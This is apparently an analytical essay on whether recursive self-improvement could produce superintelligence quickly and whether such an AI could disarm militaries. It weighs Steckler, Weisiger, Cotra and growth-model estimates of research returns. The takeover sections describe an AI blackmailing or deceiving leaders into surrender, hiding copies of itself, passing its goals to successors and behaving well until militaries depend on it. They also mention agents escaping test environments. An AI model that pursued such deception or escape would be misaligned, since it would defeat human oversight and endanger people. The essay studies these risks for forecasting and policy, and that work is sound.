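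Economists describe this kind of loss with the parameter λ, called "stepping on toes" because people working on the same thing get in one another's way. If the number of agents grows by a factor of N, their useful output grows by a factor of N to the power λ. Ord's figures imply a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the lower value held for AI research, going from 300 researchers to Aschenbrenner's 100 million would multiply useful research labour by almost 600, instead of by more than 300,000. Most of the extra labour would be wasted, but the increase would still be huge. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, and Clark reports that Ord concluded swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

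This is a good reply to the claim that swarms barely help, though nobody knows whether a rule that fits small swarms would hold for a hundred million agents. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is also evidence against the strongest version of Naam's claim. Smith noted when he introduced Naam's post that many people credit a large swarm with that result. The problem was hard, but we can't tell from one success how far a single agent would have got with the same number of tokens.

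### The work between the tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean something that can be as transformative as electricity or the internet, which took decades to change how people live. They object to treating AI like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

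In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) correct readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They add that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Their thesis never depended on the performance of any one model, so a single strong model doesn't refute it.

Narayanan applied the idea to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of the company's research Claude was doing. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of this work by August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan answered in an online note that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress are all different, and that faster progress is not the same as recursive self-improvement, let alone an intelligence explosion.

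Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks, and this would limit the pace of progress. He accepts that AI could do every separate task in AI research, but doubts that this would amount to doing the research. In his own tests, AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended work. He leaves those results out of his argument because AI may soon overcome these limits.

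Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also points to science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

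How much a human bottleneck slows progress depends on how long the human part takes. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, even instantaneous AI could make the whole process at most ten times faster, which would be enough for a decade of progress in a year. If they had to do only a hundredth, the limit would be a hundred times. So even if Narayanan is right that people will stay in the process, something very like an intelligence explosion could still happen.

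Cindy Wu raised a related objection on the social network X, in reply to Patel's essay. She wrote that before an AI can raise a score, somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score the AI can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist. When companies train a language model, they check how well it predicts text kept out of the training data, which is easy to measure and tracks progress closely. He also suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or testing whether an AI that had seen only data from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

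He added that learning methods tend to work well beyond the tests on which they first succeed. Researchers invented the transformer to improve on the best translation systems, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Developers first built reasoning models to solve high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and now use them in many fields.

Patel has the stronger argument about training methods, because a company can test whether a new method makes learning more efficient without first defining intelligence. He is less convincing about the broader tests. A company that trained its AI for the video-game test might get one that is good at video games and little else. People would still have to notice such failures, though that might not take much of their time.

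The software precedent is also weaker than it first looks, because a company that writes code faster still has to find out what its customers want, while an AI company can measure many of its improvements directly. At Anthropic, at least, heavy use of AI has coincided with faster progress, though it is unclear how much of the speedup AI caused.

Narayanan doesn't think the human bottleneck is guaranteed to last. He welcomes it because it gives people chances to oversee the work, and he warns that they could lose this control under "full RSI", his term for a closed loop with no people in it. He would rather governments regulate that loop than limit computing power. In his view, then, a slower takeoff depends partly on companies and governments choosing it.

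### From AI research to everything else

Even complete automation of AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project used METR's findings at Anthropic to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and possibly TED-AI by the end of that year. Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed those findings in an earlier explainer, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they are evidence only for the first forecast.

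The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more stage of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research brings both closer. Tadepalli points out that people with longer forecasts usually dispute this, because they think the step to TED-AI depends on things outside AI companies, such as collecting data in other fields. METR looked at how far AI has automated AI research, which doesn't help settle this disagreement.

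As a made-up example, suppose METR's findings lead two people to raise their chance of a SAR in 2027 from 30% to 80%. One thinks there is an 80% chance that TED-AI would follow within months, so her estimate of the chance that both happen rises from 24% to 64%. The other thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would follow that quickly, so his estimate rises from 3% to 8%. They now disagree more about the chance of both, even though they responded equally to the same evidence.

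Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to take a side. His argument is about what the evidence can support, and he is right about that. Separately, he thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit for Anthropic's speedup.

Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason to doubt that self-improvement already decides which company leads. DeepMind's public models went from far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's to roughly level in about six months. They should have fallen further behind if better internal models gave those two companies a growing advantage. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's internal models are probably still weaker. The recovery is decent evidence against a runaway lead in 2026, but it doesn't show what would happen once a company had automated all of its research.

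Patel addressed the wider doubt in a reply to a commenter called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and had seen nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he said that GPT-6, though it can't do his video editor's job, is far better than GPT-3 at basically every task. He thinks progress in AI research will keep producing such general gains, so AI needs to become excellent only at the narrow job of AI research before it improves at other jobs too.

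This answers Jim's objection. An AI that disappoints in most offices could still automate AI research, so its performance there isn't strong evidence against Patel's forecast. It is a weaker reply to the people Tadepalli has in mind. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also added chips and collected more data, including data from many other fields, so that progress doesn't show how general the gains would be if only the research improved.

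Patel's best evidence on data is a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, using perhaps as much as $100,000 of computing. They found that from 2019 to 2026, better datasets did more than better model designs to improve pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, and Patel notes that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field.

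Data can be very important to AI progress without every improvement in it requiring new experts, because filtering existing text can also improve it. But filtering only works on what people have already written, and much of what an engineer or a military officer knows has never been written down. If AI needs long practice in a field to master it, better filtering won't provide that practice.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about

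Data came up again when Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel expected an argument but found that they agreed on a lot. They differed mainly on the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil puts at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. In the debate itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

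Erdil thinks a software intelligence explosion could happen, but that the evidence isn't good enough to give it a high probability. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI by many factors of ten before the gains fizzled out, while chips and data, apart from what AI generates, stayed roughly fixed. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Like Naam, Erdil mainly doubts that the gains would last long enough.

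His median date of 2040 for full automation is consistent with that 20% because he is uncertain how strong the loop is. Everything could happen very soon if the loop is strong, but full automation could take well over a decade if it is weak.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies seem close to automating the whole research process, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data would "melt away relatively quickly", and that AI would become able to learn fast from all sorts of experience.

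If Kokotajlo is right, the bottleneck Tadepalli describes would also disappear. His account of how the problem could go away is coherent, but he gives little new evidence that it would, and he assumes the large acceleration that Erdil doubts. If the feedback loop stopped after a modest gain, AI might still need a great deal of data, which companies would have to collect.

They agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that our civilisation needs a sensible plan either way. They also agreed that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require some kind of global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and they disagreed about how well AIs would treat people whom they greatly outnumber and outthink.

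Events in 2027 should help show whose view is more accurate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online video-game store, and can control robots to do simple chores like folding laundry at roughly human speed. That would still be fast progress. But if AI can do those things at the end of 2027 and AI companies still depend on human researchers, Erdil's forecast will look more accurate than Kokotajlo's.

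### Whether the speed matters

Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has come to suspect that this is the wrong discussion. When he introduced Naam's first post, he said that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

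Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower than its proponents expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that the effects on the world will be more gradual. They don't show that AI is heading towards a different outcome. He knows of no conclusive argument even about the speed, so in his view society has to make decisions on the basis that the people predicting superintelligence soon might be right.

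Smith's point is a good one about whether AI will ever become powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is less persuasive about whether AI could catch an army unprepared. Between 2027 and 2040 a government could replace its weakest networks, build its own AI and see what each new generation of systems can do before the next one arrives. It could also spend those years handing more of its armed forces over to AI, which is how Christiano thought people might lose control back when he expected a gradual takeoff.

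## The case that armed forces would be hard to disarm even for a superintelligence

Even if an AI soon outthinks every general, an army is mostly people, vehicles and weapons spread over thousands of places, and it isn't obvious how intelligence alone could disarm it.

Jake Steckler makes the fullest recent case for this doubt in an October 2026 essay disputing Cotra's account of a rogue swarm. He commanded a company as a US Army aviation officer and now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He takes recent incidents seriously, including AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked companies, but he doesn't think they are the start of a military overthrow. He would rather warn officials about badly controlled AI in military systems, because he thinks they will probably dismiss dramatic takeover stories and many of the same precautions would help against both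 dangers.

### Three routes to beating an army

Steckler sets three preconditions for a takeover by force. The AI has to want one, it has to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people have to be careless enough to give it the power. If a hostile government directs the AI, only the second condition remains in question, because that government supplies the motive and deliberately gives the AI the power.

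He then describes three routes, which an AI could combine. It could take over existing weapons, which in the most common version of the story are AI-enabled drones that the military built and put under AI control. It could build its own weapons, by running automated factories or persuading enough people to make them. Or it could persuade or force militaries not to fight. It might threaten, blackmail or coax leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody would risk resisting.

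### Two million troops and their equipment

The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of fighters and bombers, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. People generally operate this equipment, keep it physically secure and don't connect it to the internet.

As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, drones included, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

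He knows this equipment well and is convincing about the equipment itself. But a helicopter that starts still needs fuel, spare parts and orders. An attacker who disrupted those could make a force much less useful without disabling any weapons, at least until the soldiers found workarounds.

A military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that is still theoretical before an AI could command its weapons. Human pilots fly most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, and the AI on board is much less general than a model like Claude. Somebody has to switch on the small drones by hand, and crews load the larger ones onto catapults.

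Militaries have usually been slow to replace old equipment and practices. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Army took twelve years to settle on a new fitness test, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026).

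These examples show how long militaries keep old equipment, not how long new equipment takes to affect how they fight. The Army of 1941 had tanks as well as horses. The old equipment still supports Steckler's case, because an AI that had taken over the modern part of an army would have to fight the rest.

Size protects an army less against new kinds of weapons, as Iraq's quick defeat in the Gulf War showed. If an AI's weapons were as far ahead of ours as the coalition's were of Iraq's, our number of rifles and trucks wouldn't much affect the outcome.

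### Do the obstacles multiply?

Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because of the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything going the AI's way. He doesn't estimate the probabilities.

If a route to disarming a military requires four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

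That calculation goes wrong if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The correct rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on down the chain. For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that AI turns out to be so capable that each step is 90% likely, and a 75% chance that it doesn't, in which case each step is only 10% likely. Each step taken alone still has a 30% chance:

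0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

But the chance of all four is now about 20 times higher:

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164

The number of routes also matters, because the AI has three and might need only one. This table uses the same invented figures and gives each route four steps.

| How the steps relate | One particular route works | At least one of three routes works |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 0.8% | 2.4% |
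| All depend on how capable AI is | 16.4% | 24.0% |

Extra routes help the AI less when they share a cause, because they tend to fail together. Three independent routes, each with a 16.4% chance of success, would give the AI a 42% chance overall, compared with 24% here.

A list of unlikely steps can be consistent with an overall chance of under 1% or of nearly one in four. The number of steps also depends on how the person making the list divides up the process. Five steps with an 87% chance each are together about as likely as one step with an even chance, but a list of five obstacles looks much more reassuring.

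Success at each step probably shares a cause, since an AI that is very good at breaking into networks may well be very good at persuasion and engineering too. But success at one step can also make the next harder. Steckler expects the physical work to take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. If the first step has a 30% chance of success and the alarm it raises cuts the next step's chance from 30% to 10%, the chance that both succeed falls from 9% to 3%.

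The number of workable routes to takeover is disputed. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces a harder choice about whether to try. An AI that expected to fail and be shut down might decide to behave, so a low chance of success also lowers the chance of an attempt.

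Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, considers a related danger, that a few people use superintelligence to take control of humanity's future. Adding up several routes, Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its users. The figures are largely gut estimates with wide ranges. Routes led by the head of an AI company contribute only about 8%, mainly because existing governments are, in Torges's view, a serious obstacle. They can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it.

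Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives Steckler a small total only if the later steps would stay unlikely for an AI that had already managed the earlier ones. His case for this is strongest where intelligence isn't the main limit, as with the years it takes to replace a fleet of helicopters.

### Why a perfect planner could still lose a war

Steckler is concerned with an AI acting for itself. The political scientist Alex Weisiger considers one country using AGI against another in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He takes no position on how soon AGI might arrive. He expects it to give a country real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people assume.

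Weisiger's first reason is that enemies learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even the best player will on average win a third of the rounds, draw a third and lose a third against someone who picks at random. He argues that in war, too, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, and would still suffer some losses when it won.

Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans fooled the French and British about where the main attack would come. But if the defenders had worked out the plan sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He writes that an AGI might have found the best available plan, but that it would still have been a gamble.

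The argument that a military can protect itself by acting randomly is good if the AI has to guess the military's plans, but weaker if the AI can discover them, because a player who can see your hand wins every round of rock-paper-scissors. Randomness also helps only when the two sides have roughly comparable options. An attacker with a much better weapon can win however the defender fights.

Weisiger also argues that modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. A superb planner could minimise the losses from attacking such a defence, but they would still be heavy. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people at cyberattacks, but he doubts that these could leave an enemy defenceless, because militaries keep critical systems off outside networks. He also thinks nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on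 the core interests of countries that have them.

Armed forces also adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even nets. Weisiger expects any AI weapon that gave one side a big advantage to become the other side's main target, so the attacker would keep losing machines and could fight only as fast as it replaced them.

How well a defender can counter new weapons depends on how fast each side invents. Suppose a defender needs six months to counter each new weapon. If the attacker introduces one every two years, the defender can counter the latest weapon three-quarters of the time. If the attacker introduces one every two months, there are always three weapons in use that the defender can't yet counter. Ukraine and Russia invent at broadly similar speeds, so their war is little evidence of what happens when one side is ten times faster. The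 faster side would still have to manufacture its inventions.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes that last point against *AI 2027* in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He argues that people who write takeover scenarios treat the world like a chessboard, where you can be sure the better player will win without knowing how. He also argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an AI would struggle to hide its preparations for a worldwide attack. His argument is about human extinction, a far bigger undertaking than disarming one country, so it has less force against a narrower attack.

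Finally, Weisiger argues that winning battles doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks that people who suspected AI propaganda might resist harder. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) sees a recent example in the war with Iran. AI helped the United States choose targets much faster, but he judges that its air campaign still failed.

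These cases show that governing a country after beating its army is hard and that faster bombing may achieve little, but they don't show that the army would survive. American forces destroyed Iraq's army in a few weeks in 2003, and Weisiger himself takes that war as a warning to militaries unprepared for modern battle. He thinks an advanced military would be much better placed, partly because it could get many of the benefits of fast AI without AGI.

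### What security leaders told OpenAI

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, early 2026) reports on interviews that four OpenAI staff members held with senior figures in national security. No interviewee claimed to be able to predict how AI would change international security, but many thought the deciding factor would be whether militaries could work AI into their planning and operations.

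Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to sitting before a feast with your jaw wired shut. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said the alarming scenario was one in which "things are integrated right". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, worried that enemies could use AI to find American forces from patterns in how they operate. If she is right, those forces would struggle to maintain the unpredictability that Weisiger's argument relies on.

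Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, described the problem as "massive uncertainty". Leaders hear some people say AI will end the human race and others say it can't add four-digit numbers. The arithmetic claim was already out of date, which suggests that some of this uncertainty comes from leaders not keeping up with AI.

Danzig's remark supports Steckler if the danger is that armies will hand control to AI, because it implies they would do so slowly. But an army that can't absorb AI also can't use it for defence, so the same slowness could leave it badly outmatched by an outside attacker.

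Pruet and colleagues also describe how better planning could suddenly become decisive. They define a planner's horizon as how many decisions ahead it can reliably think, and a trap as a move that looks good at first but turns out badly later. Suppose a trap takes eight decisions to go wrong. Planners that can see five or seven decisions ahead both fall into it, but one that can see eight avoids it and can set it for others. An advantage in planning might therefore seem to make no difference for years and then matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't measure how often real wars contain such traps.

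### If forces change faster than they used to

The most common reply to Steckler is that he describes today's forces and today's pace of change. To show how badly plans based on that pace could turn out, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a hundred years of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went on patrol, detection technology would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's working life. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, but the example shows how a weapon could become obsolete without anyone replacing or hacking it.

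The Pentagon is also trying to adopt AI faster. In May 2026 it increased the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry report on the defence website War on the Rocks. A presidential memorandum the next month called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the war with Iran showed AI is already central to how America fights.

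Steckler considers which barriers would survive a total war with a country as strong as China. He expects political resistance to collapse early, procurement to speed up, and commanders to give up old habits once they see the harm those habits do. But the United States would still lack its own supply of some of the batteries, rare earth minerals and older chips that drones need, and it would have to retrain its troops and reorganise its supply lines. In the Second World War, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing the tests, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

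His argument is well supported for drones and other machines, but he accepts that software spreads more easily. An AI that chooses targets or directs supplies could have a lot of influence over a force even if all its trucks and rifles were decades old.

### If the AI waits

A patient AI could avoid fighting the army that Steckler describes by behaving well until armed forces depended on it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects competition to create this dependence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, each country would need AI to defend itself against other countries' AI-run militaries. She thinks that if the American and Chinese systems were both seriously disloyal, they might cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*, even if they had different goals.

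Steckler says people would have to be careless to let this happen, but a military could come to rely on AI through a long series of changes that each made it safer or more effective. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar shift among aircraft pilots, who have gone from flying by hand to supervising systems that do much of the flying. Navy F/A-18 pilots are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles it better and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

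Waiting also gives an AI more chances, because an AI that can recognise the right moment doesn't need every obstacle to be low all the time. Suppose conditions have a 2% chance of being right for a takeover each year. If each year is independent, the chance that they are right at least once in 20 years is about 33%.

But a disloyal AI takes risks by waiting. AI companies replace their models often, so it would have to pass its goals on to its successors or keep copies of itself hidden. Researchers would have years to notice its disloyalty, and rival AIs might expose it. Waiting also conflicts with the original claim that AI could move quickly, because an AI that needs 15 years of military modernisation before it can act can't disarm anyone within months of becoming superintelligent.

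### How the timing affects the case

Steckler's strongest argument is that existing forces are too large, too old and too disconnected for an AI to seize. This argument is more convincing the sooner superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence in 2027 would face almost exactly the military he describes, with crews flying the helicopters and soldiers launching the drones, but much of that equipment may be gone by 2045.

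People who expect both a very fast takeoff and a rapid military takeover can't assume that armed forces will already have handed their weapons to AI. Unless there is a crash programme to hand them over, a superintelligence in 2027 would mostly have to build new weapons or get people to stand down.

Steckler's figures are weakest as evidence that an AI couldn't make forces stand down. Two million troops take their orders from a small number of people, and an AI wouldn't need to disable any helicopters to deceive or blackmail those at the top. Officers further down would still have to obey a surrender order that made no sense to them, but the size of the army is little evidence of whether they would.

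## Whether AI research can speed itself up faster than it gets harder

How soon an army might face a superintelligence depends a good deal on how fast AI improves once AI does the research. More capable AI would do more research, but each discovery tends to be harder to make than the last. Aschenbrenner thinks the extra research would outweigh the growing difficulty, at least for long enough to reach superintelligence. Naam thinks the difficulty would outweigh the extra research, and Erdil thinks it easily could.

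Economists have a simple model for comparing the two effects. They adapted it from one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The growth model and r

Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Let E stand for research effort. In the model, software improves at this rate:

Growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

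The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter from the discussion of swarms. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, then once software has become four times as efficient, the same effort improves it half as fast.

While people do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, E rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of E gives:

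Growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Growth speeds up as the software improves if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a constant pace.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When human effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, the two effects in the first equation must balance, so software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If the number of researchers doubles in a year while software efficiency doubles 1.2 times, r is 1.2.

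Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over AI research. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long 20 doublings, about a millionfold improvement, would take.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the 20th doubling | Time for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 8 days | 11 months |
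| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 1 month | 20 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 3.7 months | 42 months |

When r is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that software would become infinitely efficient after about 15 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. When r is 0.8, progress slows from the beginning, but software still improves a millionfold in three and a half years. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every total in the table would be twelve times as long.

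### Where the estimates of r come from

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for the research group Forethought. They looked for fields where someone had measured both how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew. Most of their figures came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

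| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at between 0.8 and 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from comparing a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

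Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because companies can improve a model further after its main training. But researchers' computing power grew every year during the period these figures cover, and it wouldn't grow in a software intelligence explosion. Allowing for that, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2. They thought an explosion was "at least decently likely", but half of that range on a logarithmic scale is below 1.

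They also point out that progress could be fast even if r were below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think that might be about as fast as the best AI improves now, when companies are also adding chips.

### How far an explosion might go

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates at first, but not how much progress there is before it runs out. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied this by simulating a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and gets no more chips. They ran the simulation many times, varying three main parameters.

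| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| How far software can improve before it reaches its limit | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the ceiling on software is between a million and ten million billion times its starting efficiency. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has gained a sixth of the orders of magnitude between its starting efficiency and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

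To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden compared AI with the human brain. They assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸ calculations to train, while a person's brain does about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. On those figures, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the range at 100 to a million times.

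They added another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is far from perfect. A person sees very little data for the size of their brain, and an expert spends only a small part of life studying their own subject. The possible gains they listed beyond human learning added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude, but they cut this to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice.

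In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software together. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

The feedback loop adds little to these two results, which would be almost the same if AI had sped up research once and the pace had then stayed constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. They also assume that the initial speed-up is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with each doubling in that range equally likely. That already gives a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold, and a 17% chance that it is at least 20-fold, which is enough for ten years of progress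 in one.

The loop matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives about a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months, whereas a constant pace would give 21%. A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 would therefore rule out the most extreme outcomes. To rule out three years' progress in one year, the sceptic would also have to dispute the initial speed-up.

The evidence for that speed-up is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be with so much extra labour, and their answers implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the estimate rose to 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

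### Are the parameters just guesses?

An obvious criticism of this simulation is that it dresses up guesses as a formal model. The way Davidson and Houlden arrived at their median for r shows how much judgement it involved:

| Step | Estimate of r after it |
|---|---|
| Start with Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Double it, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training | 4 |
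| Lower it because the computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it because researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Lower it for easy discoveries that people will have made by 2030 | 1.2 |

There is much less evidence for the later steps than for the starting figure. The doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. If the right factor were 1.4 and the other steps stayed the same, r would be 0.84 and progress would slow from the start.

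Davidson and Houlden accept most of this criticism. They write that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influenced the results, and they don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They still defend a rougher conclusion, that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI.

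They tested this with two other versions of the simulation. Allowing time to retrain each new model hardly changed the results. When AI took over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%. Readers can also enter their own numbers on a website. Together these are a fair answer to the charge of false precision, but the versions share most of their guesses, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

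In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that both the data and the equation are poor. They had tried to estimate r for language models by counting papers on language processing. But language models also depend on ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Counting all the research that contributed might raise the estimate of r, since effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies.

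The equation came from studying economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the inputs could grow by orders of magnitude. The equation implies that with unlimited researchers, software would improve infinitely fast. But Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

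### When chips are the limit

The objection Aschenbrenner took most seriously was that automated researchers would run short of chips for their experiments. The strength of this objection depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the company can replace one input with the other fairly easily. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits output.

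A Cobb-Douglas function is a formula for output in which the elasticity is exactly 1. With equal shares for computing power and labour, it is:

Output = compute^0.5 × labour^0.5

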